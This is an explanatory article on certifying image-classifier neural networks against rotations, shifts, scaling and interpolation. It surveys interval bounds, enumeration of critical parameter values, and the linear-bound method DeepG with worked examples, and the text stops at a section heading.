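# Certifying neural networks against image transformations: limits of scale and the difficulty of compositions

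## What a certificate against image transformations states

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label such as "stop sign" or "7". Networks often fail to recognise an object in a photograph turned by ten degrees, though a person still can. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to roughly a tenth of their width. They tried 775 combinations per image and counted an image as correct only if the network labelled every version correctly. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels) and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

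A search like this can find failures but cannot rule them out, because an angle can take any real value. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give the example of a sweep from 0° to 90° in a million steps. If the network is right at 30° and at 30.00009°, some angle in between may still fool it. This worry has some basis, because when Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that fool ImageNet networks, they found them scattered in separate patches.

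A certifier, also called a verifier, is a program that takes a trained network, one image and a range of transformations, and tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every transformation in the range. If it succeeds, the proof is called a certificate.

### The transformed image

Given an image x, the classifier f computes a score for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. The network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

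The transformation parameters κ are the numbers that specify a transformation. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) writes them as κ = (α, β, μ), where α sets the contrast, β the brightness, and μ the spatial part, such as an angle or a scaling factor. The user of a certifier chooses an interval of allowed values for each of the d parameters, and together these intervals form the parameter box B. For example, rotation by up to 10° in either direction, combined with small changes in contrast and brightness, gives a box with d = 3.

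Software computes the transformed image backwards. If it pushed the original pixels forwards, they would land between the grid positions and leave holes. So it starts from each position (u, v) of the output, applies the inverse of the spatial transformation to find the place in the original that belongs there (the preimage), reads off a value at that place, and adjusts contrast and brightness:

new value at (u, v) = α · I(T⁻¹(u, v)) + β

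Here T is the spatial transformation with parameters μ, and I is the interpolation rule that supplies a value between grid points. With α = 1 and β = 0 the last step changes nothing. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, list the inverses for the four usual spatial transformations, with coordinates measured from the centre of the image:

| Transformation | Parameters in μ | Preimage of (u, v) |
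|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle θ | (u cos θ + v sin θ, −u sin θ + v cos θ) |
| Translation | shifts δ₁, δ₂ | (u − δ₁, v − δ₂) |
| Scaling | factor λ | (u/λ, v/λ) |
| Shearing | factor s | (u − s·v, v) |

The preimage seldom falls exactly on a pixel. Bilinear interpolation, the standard rule in this literature, takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it. Suppose the preimage lies in the grid cell whose lower-left corner is (i, j), a fraction a of the way across the cell and a fraction b of the way up. Writing p for the original pixel values, the rule is

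I = (1 − a)(1 − b) · p(i, j) + a(1 − b) · p(i+1, j) + (1 − a)b · p(i, j+1) + ab · p(i+1, j+1)

Balunović and colleagues work through these steps for one pixel of an MNIST digit. They number the pixels with odd integers, so that neighbours are 2 apart and the centre of the image is (0, 0). For the output pixel at (5, 1) and a rotation of −45°, the rotation formula gives the preimage (2√2, 3√2), or about (2.83, 4.24). This point lies in the cell between 1 and 3 horizontally and between 3 and 5 vertically, 91% of the way across and 62% of the way up. The pixel at (3, 5) therefore gets a weight of about 57%, the one at (3, 3) about 35%, and the other two share the remaining 8%. The resulting pixel value is about 0.30, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

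Near the border, the preimage can fall outside the original image, so a padding rule has to supply a value. That rule is part of the statement that the certifier proves. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) tried to certify CIFAR-10 images against a sideways turn of the camera of up to 2.5°. They succeeded on 34% of the images with black padding and on 42% when they repeated the edge pixels.

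### The property to prove

Let t be the true class of the image and x(κ) the transformed image. The certifier has to show that

fₜ(x(κ)) − fᵢ(x(κ)) > 0 for every κ in B and every other class i.

The difference on the left is the margin of the true class over class i. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) express the same property as a minimisation in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*. Let γᵢ be the smallest margin over class i for any κ in the box. The property holds exactly when every γᵢ is positive.

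Finding γᵢ itself is hard because the scores are a non-convex function of the pixels, so a minimiser can get stuck in a local minimum. The pixels are in turn a nonlinear function of κ, with a kink wherever a preimage crosses from one grid cell into the next, which makes the minimisation harder still. Most certifiers therefore compute a lower bound on γᵢ instead. If the bound is positive, so is γᵢ, and the proof is complete, but a negative bound leaves the sign of γᵢ undetermined.

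Such a certificate applies to one image, one network, one box, and one rule for interpolation and padding. It also works in only one direction, from the certified image to its transformed versions. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out that a deployed system may receive an image x′ that has already been rotated. A certificate around x′ does not imply that the network gives x′ and the unrotated original the same label, because rotating x′ back by the same angle interpolates a second time and produces a slightly blurred version of the original.

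### Why a ball of small pixel changes will not do

Most work on certifying networks concerns a different set of images, those close to x pixel by pixel. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every image in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. Other ℓp balls limit the differences summed over all pixels, with the form of the sum depending on p. Good tools exist for such balls, and reusing them unchanged for rotations would be convenient.

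Balls of the usual sizes, however, do not contain the transformed images. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports the distances between the CIFAR-10 test images and scaled, rotated and shifted copies of them. None of the copies fell inside the usual balls, though they look much the same as the originals to a person. Robustness inside a ball also does not carry over to rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks trained against worst-case ℓ∞ changes. Under the search over rotations and shifts, these networks had 1.2% accuracy on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 26% and 3% for ordinary networks.

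An ℓ∞ ball large enough to contain the rotated images consists almost entirely of noisy images that no rotation could produce. Balunović and colleagues sample the value of the pixel at (5, 1) at several angles and find 0.98 at 0.1 radians (about 6°) and 0.44 at 0.7 radians (about 40°). A ball that contains both images must have a radius of at least 0.27, half the difference. It also contains every image whose 784 pixel values each differ from the center's by up to 0.27, independently of one another. The rotated images form only a curve in the 784-dimensional space of images, because the angle alone determines every pixel. A network can therefore classify every rotated image correctly and still misclassify much of the ball.

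Mohapatra and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch for hue shifts, which also have a single parameter. For one CIFAR-10 network, they converted the shift into an ℓ∞ ball and ran a standard verifier, which certified shifts of about 0.2° around the colour wheel on average. Keeping hue as the one free parameter raised the average to about 21°, and splitting the range into pieces raised it to 58°. Their grid search first found failures at an average of 87°, so the limit from the ball was a very poor estimate of where the network actually fails.

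### Enclose, then bound

The exact set of transformed images is too irregular for a verifier to take as input, so most certifiers work in two stages, which Durand and colleagues call the front end and the back end.

The front end replaces the set of transformed images with an enclosure, a larger set that has a simpler description and is guaranteed to contain every x(κ). The crudest enclosure gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value, while tighter ones bound each pixel by linear functions of κ. The back end propagates the enclosure through the network to compute a lower bound on the score of the true class and an upper bound on the score of each other class. If the lower bound exceeds all the upper bounds, the network assigns the label t to every image in the enclosure, and therefore to every transformed image.

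This division is practical because the back end can be an existing verifier for pixel changes. Balunović and colleagues built only a new front end, DeepG, and passed its output to an existing verifier, DeepPoly. Mohapatra and colleagues instead wrote the transformation as extra layers in front of the network, so that a single tool could bound the whole computation, starting from the transformation's parameters.

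Either way, a loose enclosure makes a proof harder, and for wide ranges it can make one impossible. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that when a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies the convex hull of the set, meaning all weighted averages of its members. An average of rotated copies over a wide range of angles may be an image of a different class, which the network would be right to label differently. The verifier then cannot prove the property, however tight its bounds are. The remedy is to cut the parameter box into smaller boxes, called splits, and prove the property on each. Splitting a range from −10° to 10° into steps of 1° requires twenty proofs, and if all succeed, the whole range is certified.

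### Sound, complete and "exact"

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, classifies certifiers by the strength of their guarantees. A deterministic certifier is always sound, meaning that it never certifies a false claim. A probabilistic certifier, which typically runs the classifier on many random variations of the input, may certify a false claim with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "deterministic certified" robustness for the stronger guarantee.

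A certifier is complete if it fails to verify an image only when some allowed change alters the label. An incomplete certifier can also fail because its bounds are too loose, and its output does not distinguish the two cases.

Certifiers built on interval bounds or linear programming are sound, deterministic and incomplete. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls sound but incomplete methods "conservative" and uses "exact" to mean complete. Some papers call the incomplete methods exact too. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021), which certifies by random sampling, describes the method of Mohapatra and colleagues as allowing "exact certification". This is understandable as a way of saying that the method has no sampling error, but the first usage is better, as the results of Mohapatra and colleagues show. For one CIFAR-10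 network, they certified rotations up to 14.8° on average, while their grid search found the first failures at 37.5° on average. An exact method would have determined whether the network fails at the angles in between.

A complete verifier does not solve this problem. Durand and colleagues used VENUS, which is complete for the enclosure it receives, but when it finds an image that the network mislabels, that image may lie in the part of the enclosure that no κ can reach. A real counterexample is a κ in the box for which the network mislabels x(κ), and anyone can check it by computing x(κ) and running the network on it.

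### Certified accuracy

Researchers summarise a certifier's results as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the certifier proves that the classification stays correct over the whole box. It cannot exceed the ordinary accuracy on untransformed images.

Published percentages can have different denominators. Balunović and colleagues report the share of correctly classified images that are certified, whereas Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues report the share of all test images. For rotations of up to 30° on MNIST, DeepG's result is therefore 87.8% in the first paper and 86% in the second. Both figures count 86 certified images, the first out of the 98 that the network classified correctly and the second out of all 100.

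Because the certifiers are incomplete, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's true robustness. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, and the two can be far apart. In one MNIST experiment, Balunović and colleagues combined scaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5° and small changes in contrast and brightness. They drew 100 random transformed versions of each correctly classified image, and the network classified all of them correctly. DeepG certified 34% of the images, leaving the other 66% with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

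## Checking every distinct transformed image

A certifier can decide every image if the transformation uses nearest-pixel rounding instead of bilinear interpolation. Rounding gives each output pixel the value of the original pixel closest to its preimage, so a tiny change of angle usually leaves the image unchanged. A range of angles therefore produces only finitely many different images, and a program can run the network on all of them without computing an enclosure. This method is sound and complete because it either confirms that the network labels every image correctly or finds an angle at which the network fails.

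### Critical parameter values

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced VeriVis, a tool built on this idea. VeriVis computes a sorted list of critical values for the transformation's parameter. Any value between two neighbours on the list produces the same image as one of those neighbours, so testing the listed values covers the whole range.

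For rotation, the list comes from simple geometry. As the angle grows, the preimage of an output pixel moves along a circle around the centre of the image. The pixel changes only when the preimage crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns of original pixels. If the preimage starts at (i, j) and meets such a line at (i′, j′), the critical angle is

arccos((i·i′ + j·j′) / (i² + j²)).

VeriVis collects these angles for every pixel and every line that its circle meets, drops those outside the allowed range, and sorts the rest.

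The list is short for a 3 by 3 image. Its pixels have coordinates −1, 0 and 1, and the halfway lines between them lie at −0.5 and 0.5. The central pixel never changes. During a quarter turn, the four pixels beside it change at 30° and 60°, and the four corner pixels change at about 24.3° and 65.7°. A quarter turn therefore has four critical angles and a full turn has sixteen, so the image has at most sixteen different rotated versions.

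VeriVis covers eleven other transformations, and several have much shorter lists. Average smoothing, median smoothing, erosion and dilation replace each pixel with the mean, median, minimum and maximum, respectively, of a surrounding square whose side is a whole number. Brightness changes in whole steps because pixel values run from 0 to 255. Contrast changes multiply those values, and 32,512 factors between 0.5 and 2 cover every possible outcome. An occluding patch can take finitely many positions, and there are three directions of reflection. Shearing, scaling and translation move the preimages across grid lines, as rotation does.

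### What VeriVis found and what it cost

Pei and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers, four networks that steer cars, and five commercial image-recognition services. For rotations of up to 2° in either direction, a 224×224-pixel image has at most 95,496 critical angles. Over ten test images, VGG-16's label changed at an average of 8,783 of them, or about 9%. Inception-v3 takes 299×299-pixel images, which have up to 225,552 critical angles in the same range. Its label changed at about 20% of them.

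The paper's headline result, successful proofs for 31.7% of images, is an average for one classifier, MobileNet, over median smoothing, erosion, dilation and reflection. Each of these transformations has only three or four critical values, and the average excludes rotation. An image passes if its label stays the same, whether or not that label is right, so the 31.7% is not a certified accuracy.

On a laptop with a graphics card, checking the classifier VGG-19 on one image took about 12 minutes for rotation, 31 minutes for shearing and about a second for reflection. Nearly all of this time goes into running the network rather than transforming the image.

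VeriVis needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on a service that keeps its network secret. Google's service took about 0.9 seconds per query, and Pei and colleagues put the price of a query at a tenth of a cent. At those rates, checking the full list of rotations for one image would take a day and cost about $95. They therefore tested the services only on transformations with shorter lists.

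The number of queries does not depend on the network. Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the time for each forward pass, and so for the whole check. But with exact methods that enumerate a network's linear pieces, the number of cases can rise steeply as the network grows.

### How the list grows with the image side

The image's side length m matters far more. Each of the m² preimages moves along a circle that crosses on the order of m grid lines, so rotation has on the order of m³ critical angles.

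A slightly finer count comes close to the numbers from VeriVis. When the image turns by a small angle Δ, in radians, a preimage at (x, y) moves about |y|Δ sideways and |x|Δ up or down, so it crosses about (|x| + |y|)Δ lines. The average of |x| + |y| over the image is m/2, so the m² preimages make about m³Δ/2 crossings in total. Pixels a quarter turn apart cross their lines at the same angles, so only a quarter of these crossings, m³Δ/8, occur at distinct angles. For a range of 4° and m = 224, this gives about 98,000, within 3% of the 95,496 that Pei and colleagues report.

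Their proof gives only a weaker bound of m⁴, because it allows each preimage to fall on any of the m² positions in the image, although its circle passes through only about m of them. Their counts grow roughly as m³. Between side 100 and side 224, the count rises from 8,370 to 95,496, a factor of 11.4, whereas m³ growth would give a factor of 11.2 and m⁴ growth a factor of 25.

Computer scientists had studied these counts earlier for image matching, the problem of finding the transformation that brings one image closest to another. Hundt (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Projective Image Matching*, credits Fredriksson and Ukkonen with the first m³ bound for rotation. Hundt and Liśkiewicz, in *A Combinatorial Geometric Approach to Linear Image Matching*, give m³ as the exact order of the number of ways rotation can rearrange the pixels. Different rearrangements can produce the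 same image, as they do for a plain grey square with grey padding. But Hundt also reports families of images with on the order of m³ different rotated versions, so in the worst case removing duplicates does not reduce the order of the count.

### Several parameters at once

With two parameters, such as an angle and a scaling factor, the condition that a given preimage lies on a given grid line is one equation in two unknowns, which describes a curve in the parameter box. With three parameters it describes a surface, and with d parameters a hypersurface of dimension d − 1. These hypersurfaces cut the box into cells. No preimage crosses a grid line within a cell, so the image stays the same there, and the program has to test one point per cell.

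With m² pixels and about m lines in each of two directions, there are about 2m³ surfaces. A corner of a cell is a point where d surfaces meet, and there are on the order of (m³)^d ways to choose d of them. If any d surfaces meet in only a few points, the numbers of corners and cells are both at most of order m^(3d).

*Combinatorial structure of rigid transformations in 2D digital images* (Ngo, Kenmochi and colleagues, 2013) works this out for rotation combined with translation, where d = 3. Each surface involves the angle and only one of the two shifts, so the surfaces can be drawn as curves in two planes, one for each shift. Each plane has about m³ curves, and any two meet at most twice during a full turn, which allows on the order of m⁶ crossing points. At any fixed angle, the curves divide the horizontal shifts into about m³ intervals and the vertical shifts into about m³ more. Each time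 the angle passes a crossing point in one plane, a new interval appears there and combines with the intervals in the other plane to form about m³ new cells. With on the order of m⁶ crossing points, the total is on the order of m⁹ cells.

They also built the full list for very small images. It has 1,033 entries for a 2 by 2 image, about 2.5 million for a 5 by 5 image and 457 million for a 9 by 9 image. The last figure is close to 9⁹ (387 million), so m⁹ is a fairly good estimate of even the size of the list.

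Affine transformations combine rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and have six parameters. Hundt and Liśkiewicz prove an upper bound of m¹⁸ for them. The surfaces are flat because the preimage is a linear function of the six parameters. Their lower bound is m¹², so the true exponent could be smaller than 18. The table gives the known orders of growth. The row for rotation and translation comes from Ngo and colleagues, and the others come from Hundt and Liśkiewicz. The last two columns evaluate the upper bound without its constant factor.

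| Transformation | d | Order of growth | m = 28 | m = 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | m² | 8 × 10² | 5 × 10⁴ |
| Scaling by one factor | 1 | m² | 8 × 10² | 5 × 10⁴ |
| Rotation | 1 | m³ | 2 × 10⁴ | 10⁷ |
| Rotation and scaling | 2 | m⁵ to m⁶ | 5 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
| Rotation and translation | 3 | at most m⁹ | 10¹³ | 10²¹ |
| Affine | 6 | m¹² to m¹⁸ | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10⁴² |

Translation and scaling produce well under m^(3d) distinct images because the preimages of many pixels cross grid lines at the same moment. Translation moves all preimages by the same amount, and scaling moves all the preimages in a column across a vertical line together.

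Every entry is a polynomial in m, and *The generic combinatorial algorithm for image matching with classes of projective transformations* (Rosenke and Liśkiewicz, 2020) describes a single polynomial-time search for all these classes and for the wider class of projective transformations. But for most combinations the exponent is too large for the search to be practical. A small network that labels a million MNIST digits per second would need about four months to check one digit under every combination of rotation and translation. VGG-19 took 5.9 milliseconds per image of side 224 in experiments by Pei and colleagues, so checking 10²¹ such images would take more than a hundred billion years.

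These figures cover full rotations and shifts across the whole image, but a certifier usually checks a smaller range of parameters. Limiting the shifts to a few pixels in each direction removes two factors of m, leaving m⁷. For a 224 × 224 image, that is still about 3 × 10¹⁶ transformed images, which VGG-19 would take roughly five million years to process.

As Ngo and colleagues note, the images of two neighbouring cells differ in only one pixel, so an image-matching program can update its measure of similarity from one image to the next instead of recomputing it. Hundt and Liśkiewicz find the best rotation in about m³ log m steps this way. A network benefits less, because one changed pixel alters some of the sums in the first layer and, through them, most of the later layers, so each new image requires nearly a full forward pass.

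VeriVis avoids the joint count by taking the critical values of each transformation separately and testing every pairing. For a rotation followed by a shift, this gives about m⁵ images (m³ times m²), far fewer than m⁹. The list is complete if the software rounds to whole pixels after each step. If the software combines the transformations first and rounds once at the end, the list misses some images. Hundt notes that neither rotating every scaled image nor scaling every rotated image produces the same set as applying both transformations at once.

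Pei and colleagues tested MobileNet on ten images with such pairings of smoothing, brightness and translation. They found more failures than the product of the failure counts for each transformation alone, so some failing combinations must include a value that causes no failure on its own.

### Why interpolation ends the listing

All these counts require the transformed image to stay constant within a cell. Bilinear interpolation violates this condition because it weights the four surrounding pixels by the preimage's exact position, so a pixel's value changes continuously as the preimage moves between two grid lines.

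Under nearest-pixel rounding, the MNIST pixel at (5, 1) from the earlier example would take the values of only three original pixels as the angle goes from 0° to 45°, changing at about 11.3° and 34.4°. With interpolation, it passes through every value between the sampled 0.98 and 0.44. Balunović and colleagues conclude that brute force, which works when the set of transformed images is finite, cannot work for their uncountable set.

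Rounding the interpolated values back to 256 levels would make the set of distinct images finite again, but much larger. A pixel can pass through as many as 255 levels while its preimage crosses a single grid cell, and with d parameters the number of images can be multiplied by this factor d times. Certifiers for interpolated images instead treat pixel values as real numbers and bound each one over a range of κ.

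## Interval and linear-programming bounds on the transformed pixels

The most direct way to bound an interpolated pixel is to run the rotation program on a range of angles instead of a single angle. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) did this in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* and obtained the first proofs that a network withstands rotation with interpolation. They also introduced DeepPoly, the verifier that DeepG uses as its back end, in that paper.

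### Interval arithmetic on a rotation

Interval arithmetic replaces every number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit. To add two intervals, the program adds their lower limits and adds their upper limits. To multiply them, it multiplies each limit of one by each limit of the other and keeps the smallest and largest products. The result contains every value that the calculation can produce, so the method is sound. But each step uses only the limits and discards information about how the values depend on the angle. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, interval arithmetic gives x − x the range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

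The same thing happens to the MNIST pixel at (5, 1) from the earlier example. When the image turns by an angle θ, the horizontal coordinate of the pixel's preimage is 5 cos θ + sin θ. As θ goes from 0° to 45°, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.71 and the sine rises from 0 to 0.71. Interval arithmetic therefore gives

[3.54, 5] + [0, 0.71] = [3.54, 5.71].

The coordinate starts at 5, peaks at 5.10 when θ is 11.3°, and falls to 4.24 at 45°. Its true range is [4.24, 5.10], and the interval is two and a half times as wide. The lower limit of 3.54 combines the cosine of 45° with the sine of 0°, but no single angle gives both values.

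The vertical coordinate is cos θ − 5 sin θ. Both terms fall as the angle grows, so they reach their extremes at the same angles, and interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [−2.83, 1]. Interval arithmetic loses precision only where the terms of a sum move in opposite directions.

The loose bound on the coordinate also loosens the bound on the interpolated value. The two intervals describe a rectangle that overlaps four grid cells. The preimage follows an arc through only two of them, crossing from one to the other at 22.6°, but an interval program has to allow for the pixel values around all four.

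Interpolation also loosens the bounds, because when one of the four weights rises, others must fall, and interval arithmetic ignores this. Yang and colleagues give the example of a 3 by 3 image scaled by up to 2% in either direction. One corner pixel has the value 0.55, its two neighbours have 0.50 and 0.53, and the central pixel has 0.49. The corner's own weight lies between 0.96 and 1, each neighbour's between 0 and 0.02, and the central pixel's between 0 and 0.0004. Multiplying each pixel value by its weight interval and adding the results gives a range of about 0.53 to 0.57. The upper limit is above 0.55, the most that any weighted average of the four pixels can be, because it uses the largest value of every weight at once, and those add up to 1.04. With black padding, the true range is 0.528 to 0.55, about half as wide.

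Singh and colleagues reduce this loss in two ways. Their program goes through the possible grid cells one at a time, narrows the preimage to that cell, and combines the results. Within each cell, it computes the pixel's range twice, by interval arithmetic and as the range spanned by the contributing pixels, and keeps the overlap.

For wide ranges of angles the bounds were still too loose, so they split the range. Running the network analysis on a split takes much more computation than bounding the pixels, so they cut each split into many finer parts, computed the pixel intervals for each part, and ran the network analysis on the smallest box that contained them all. As the parts become finer, this box approaches the true range of every pixel over the split.

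Even the tightest possible box, like the ℓ∞ ball, lets the pixels vary independently. To preserve their shared dependence on the angle, the bounds must be functions of κ.

### Linear bounds built one operation at a time

A linear bound on a pixel has the form w · κ + b, where w holds one slope for each transformation parameter in κ and b is a constant. If two pixel values both increase with the rotation angle, their linear bounds both depend on the angle, and much of the change cancels when the network subtracts one pixel from the other.

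Balunović and colleagues first tried to derive such bounds the same way as the intervals, one operation of the transformation at a time. The most precise tool for this is the polyhedra method, which can represent any linear relation among the variables. Its worst-case running time is exponential in the number of variables, and every pixel adds a variable. They therefore used DeepPoly's restricted version, which keeps one lower and one upper linear constraint for each value, and wrote new rules for addition and multiplication.

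Adding two linear functions gives another linear function, but multiplying them gives a curved one, so each multiplication needs a new linear approximation. The error from that approximation carries into the next operation. Bilinear interpolation multiplies a horizontal weight by a vertical weight for every contributing pixel, so the errors accumulate. DeepG avoids this accumulation by directly bounding the whole calculation, from κ to the final pixel value, as one function.

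### DeepG on one pixel

For each pixel and each split, DeepG looks for a lower plane that stays below the pixel's value p(κ) throughout the split and leaves as little space as possible underneath it. The quantity to minimise is the average gap

L(w, b) = (1/V) ∫ (p(κ) − w · κ − b) dκ,

where V is the volume of the split. The upper plane is the mirror image of this problem. With a single parameter, each plane is a line.

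The problem is hard to solve exactly because the integral has no convenient formula and the plane has to stay below p at infinitely many points. DeepG solves an easier version on a few sampled points, then corrects the answer. Balunović and colleagues illustrate the procedure on the pixel at (5, 1), for angles φ between 0 and π/4 radians (45°).

DeepG samples some angles, computes the pixel's value at each, and finds the line on or below all these values with the smallest average gap to them. This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software can solve exactly. The best lower line for the five samples below is 1.07 − 0.9φ.

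| Angle φ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Line 1.07 − 0.9φ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0 |

The line's average height over the samples equals its height at their average angle, 0.38. The linear program therefore raises the line as far as possible at that angle, until it touches the first and last samples.

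**Bounding the violation.** The line may still rise above the pixel's value between or beyond the samples. At φ = 0 it stands at 1.07, although no pixel value exceeds 1. DeepG therefore needs the largest value, over the whole split, of

f(φ) = 1.07 − 0.9φ − p(φ).

With a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast f can change, a finite number of evaluations is enough to bound f everywhere. If f changes by at most L per radian, then on an interval of width h it exceeds its midpoint value by at most Lh/2. With several parameters, each adds a term of this form.

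DeepG uses this fact in a branch-and-bound search. It keeps a list of boxes that together cover the split, each with an upper bound on f. At each step, it takes the box with the highest bound, cuts it into smaller boxes, and evaluates f at their centres. It discards any box whose bound is no greater than the best value found so far plus a tolerance ε, and it stops when no boxes remain.

DeepG computes the Lipschitz constants by applying interval arithmetic to the derivatives of f. A loose constant slows the search because it has to split more boxes, but the final error still stays within ε. The intervals can also speed up the search. If the derivative with respect to one parameter has the same sign throughout a box, the maximum lies on a face of the box, so the search can drop that parameter there.

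In the example, the search finds a violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02. DeepG therefore lowers the line by their sum, 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.9φ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle from 0° to 45°.

The enclosure always contains the true pixel values, whichever random samples are drawn. Unlucky samples produce a badly placed line and a large shift, which make the enclosure loose.

### How tight the planes are

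Balunović and colleagues prove that DeepG's planes are asymptotically optimal. Let (w\*, b\*) be the best possible lower plane for a split. For every δ > 0 there is a number of samples beyond which, with high probability, DeepG's plane satisfies

|L(w, b) − L(w\*, b\*)| < δ + ε.

With enough samples and a small enough tolerance, the average gap therefore comes as close as desired to that of the best plane. The theorem compares DeepG only with other single planes, so it does not bound the distance between the best plane and the curve, which can be large.

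In an experiment with rotation by up to 2° and scaling by up to 5%, DeepG came close to this optimum with few samples. The table gives the approximation error, which is the average distance between the lower and upper planes, and the time needed to compute the planes.

| Samples | Tolerance ε | Approximation error | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
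| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

Reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 took a tenth of a second longer and raised the certified share by more than 40 percentage points. The setting in the last row took 38 times as long as 0.01 and added less than two points. The error levels off near 0.005 because the pixel's value is a curved function of κ, which no plane can match exactly, however well DeepG places it.

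The three kinds of enclosure give very different results on single transformations. Balunović and colleagues report these shares of certified images:

| Transformation | Intervals | Linear bounds, one operation at a time | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling by up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing by up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

Linear bounds are better than intervals even when the program builds them step by step, but most of the improvement comes from bounding the whole calculation at once.

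A second comparison, between only intervals and DeepG, controls for computing time. Both methods used the same splits and the same verifier, and Balunović and colleagues refined the interval method until it took about as long as DeepG. For rotations of up to 30° on MNIST, intervals certified 7.1% of the correctly classified images and DeepG certified 87.8%. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the figures were 0% and 77%, and for rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10 they were 28.4% and 87.8%. The difference therefore comes from the enclosure, not from the verifier or the computing time.

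### Several planes per pixel

If a single plane cannot follow the curve, an obvious remedy is to use more than one. Batten and colleagues bound each pixel from below by the highest of q planes and from above by the lowest of q planes:

max over j of (wⱼ · κ + bⱼ) ≤ p(κ) ≤ min over j of (w′ⱼ · κ + b′ⱼ).

Their experiments use q = 2. Finding the best pair of planes jointly is difficult because the region where each plane matters depends on the other plane, so they fix the regions first. Their code computes single-plane bounds, splits the samples at the point where the pixel's value is furthest from the opposite bound, and solves one linear program for each part. Each linear program minimises the gap over its own part only, but keeps its plane on the correct side of all the samples. A Lipschitz search like DeepG's then shifts the planes to make them sound.

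For the five samples from DeepG's example, adding a second upper plane, which is a line here, reduces the average gap between the bound and the pixel's value from 0.105 to 0.003. The best single upper line, 1.02 − 0.25φ, fits well at small angles, but at φ = 0.7 it gives 0.85 where the pixel's value is 0.44. The method of Batten and colleagues splits the samples at φ = 0.4, where the value is furthest above the lower line, adds a second upper line, 1.665 − 1.75φ, and uses the lower of the two upper lines at each angle. A second lower line would not help. The higher of two lines always bends upwards and these samples bend downwards, so the straight line through the first and last samples is already the best fit.

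The benefit therefore depends on the shape of the curve. Batten and colleagues find that two planes work best for a curve with one sharp bend. For a curve with many bends, the two planes become nearly parallel. Adding more planes brings the enclosure closer to the convex hull of the curve, which is the tightest enclosure that planes can give.

DeepPoly cannot use the extra planes, because it stores only one lower and one upper constraint for each value. Batten and colleagues pass the planes to VENUS, which is based on mixed-integer linear programming, where some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU, a variable equal to 0 or 1 records whether the neuron's input is negative or positive, so the program can represent the network exactly.

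They tested 50 MNIST images without splitting the parameter range, with a 30-minute limit per image. On a small convolutional network, the second plane raised the share of images certified from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10° and from 18% to 50% for shearing. The average time for the rotations fell from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds, since a tighter enclosure leaves the solver fewer cases to explore. On a network with only two layers, the results hardly changed.

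The two-layer results also illustrate the earlier warning about counterexamples found inside an enclosure. For shearing, VENUS returned counterexamples for 80% of the images with one plane and proofs for 26% with two. These shares add up to more than 100%, so if both runs used the same 50 images, at least three images had a supposed counterexample in the first run and a proof in the second. Those counterexamples cannot have been real sheared images, although Batten and colleagues count them as valid.

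Splitting the range made the second plane matter less, because the curve is almost straight on a narrow split and one plane fits it well. For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, split into ten, DeepG reached 87.8%, single planes with VENUS reached 90.8%, and two planes reached 92.9%. In a CIFAR-10 test that combined rotation with shearing, the three figures were 54.2%, 65% and 66%, so nearly all of the gain came from the change of verifier.

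Splitting and adding planes are two ways to deal with the same curvature. Batten and colleagues prefer extra planes because each split requires another run of the verifier, whereas an extra plane requires solving only some small linear programs. This argument is strong when the verifier is a mixed-integer solver that may take many minutes per run, but much weaker when a run takes a fraction of a second.

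### Super-DeepG: a closed form and a fixed mesh

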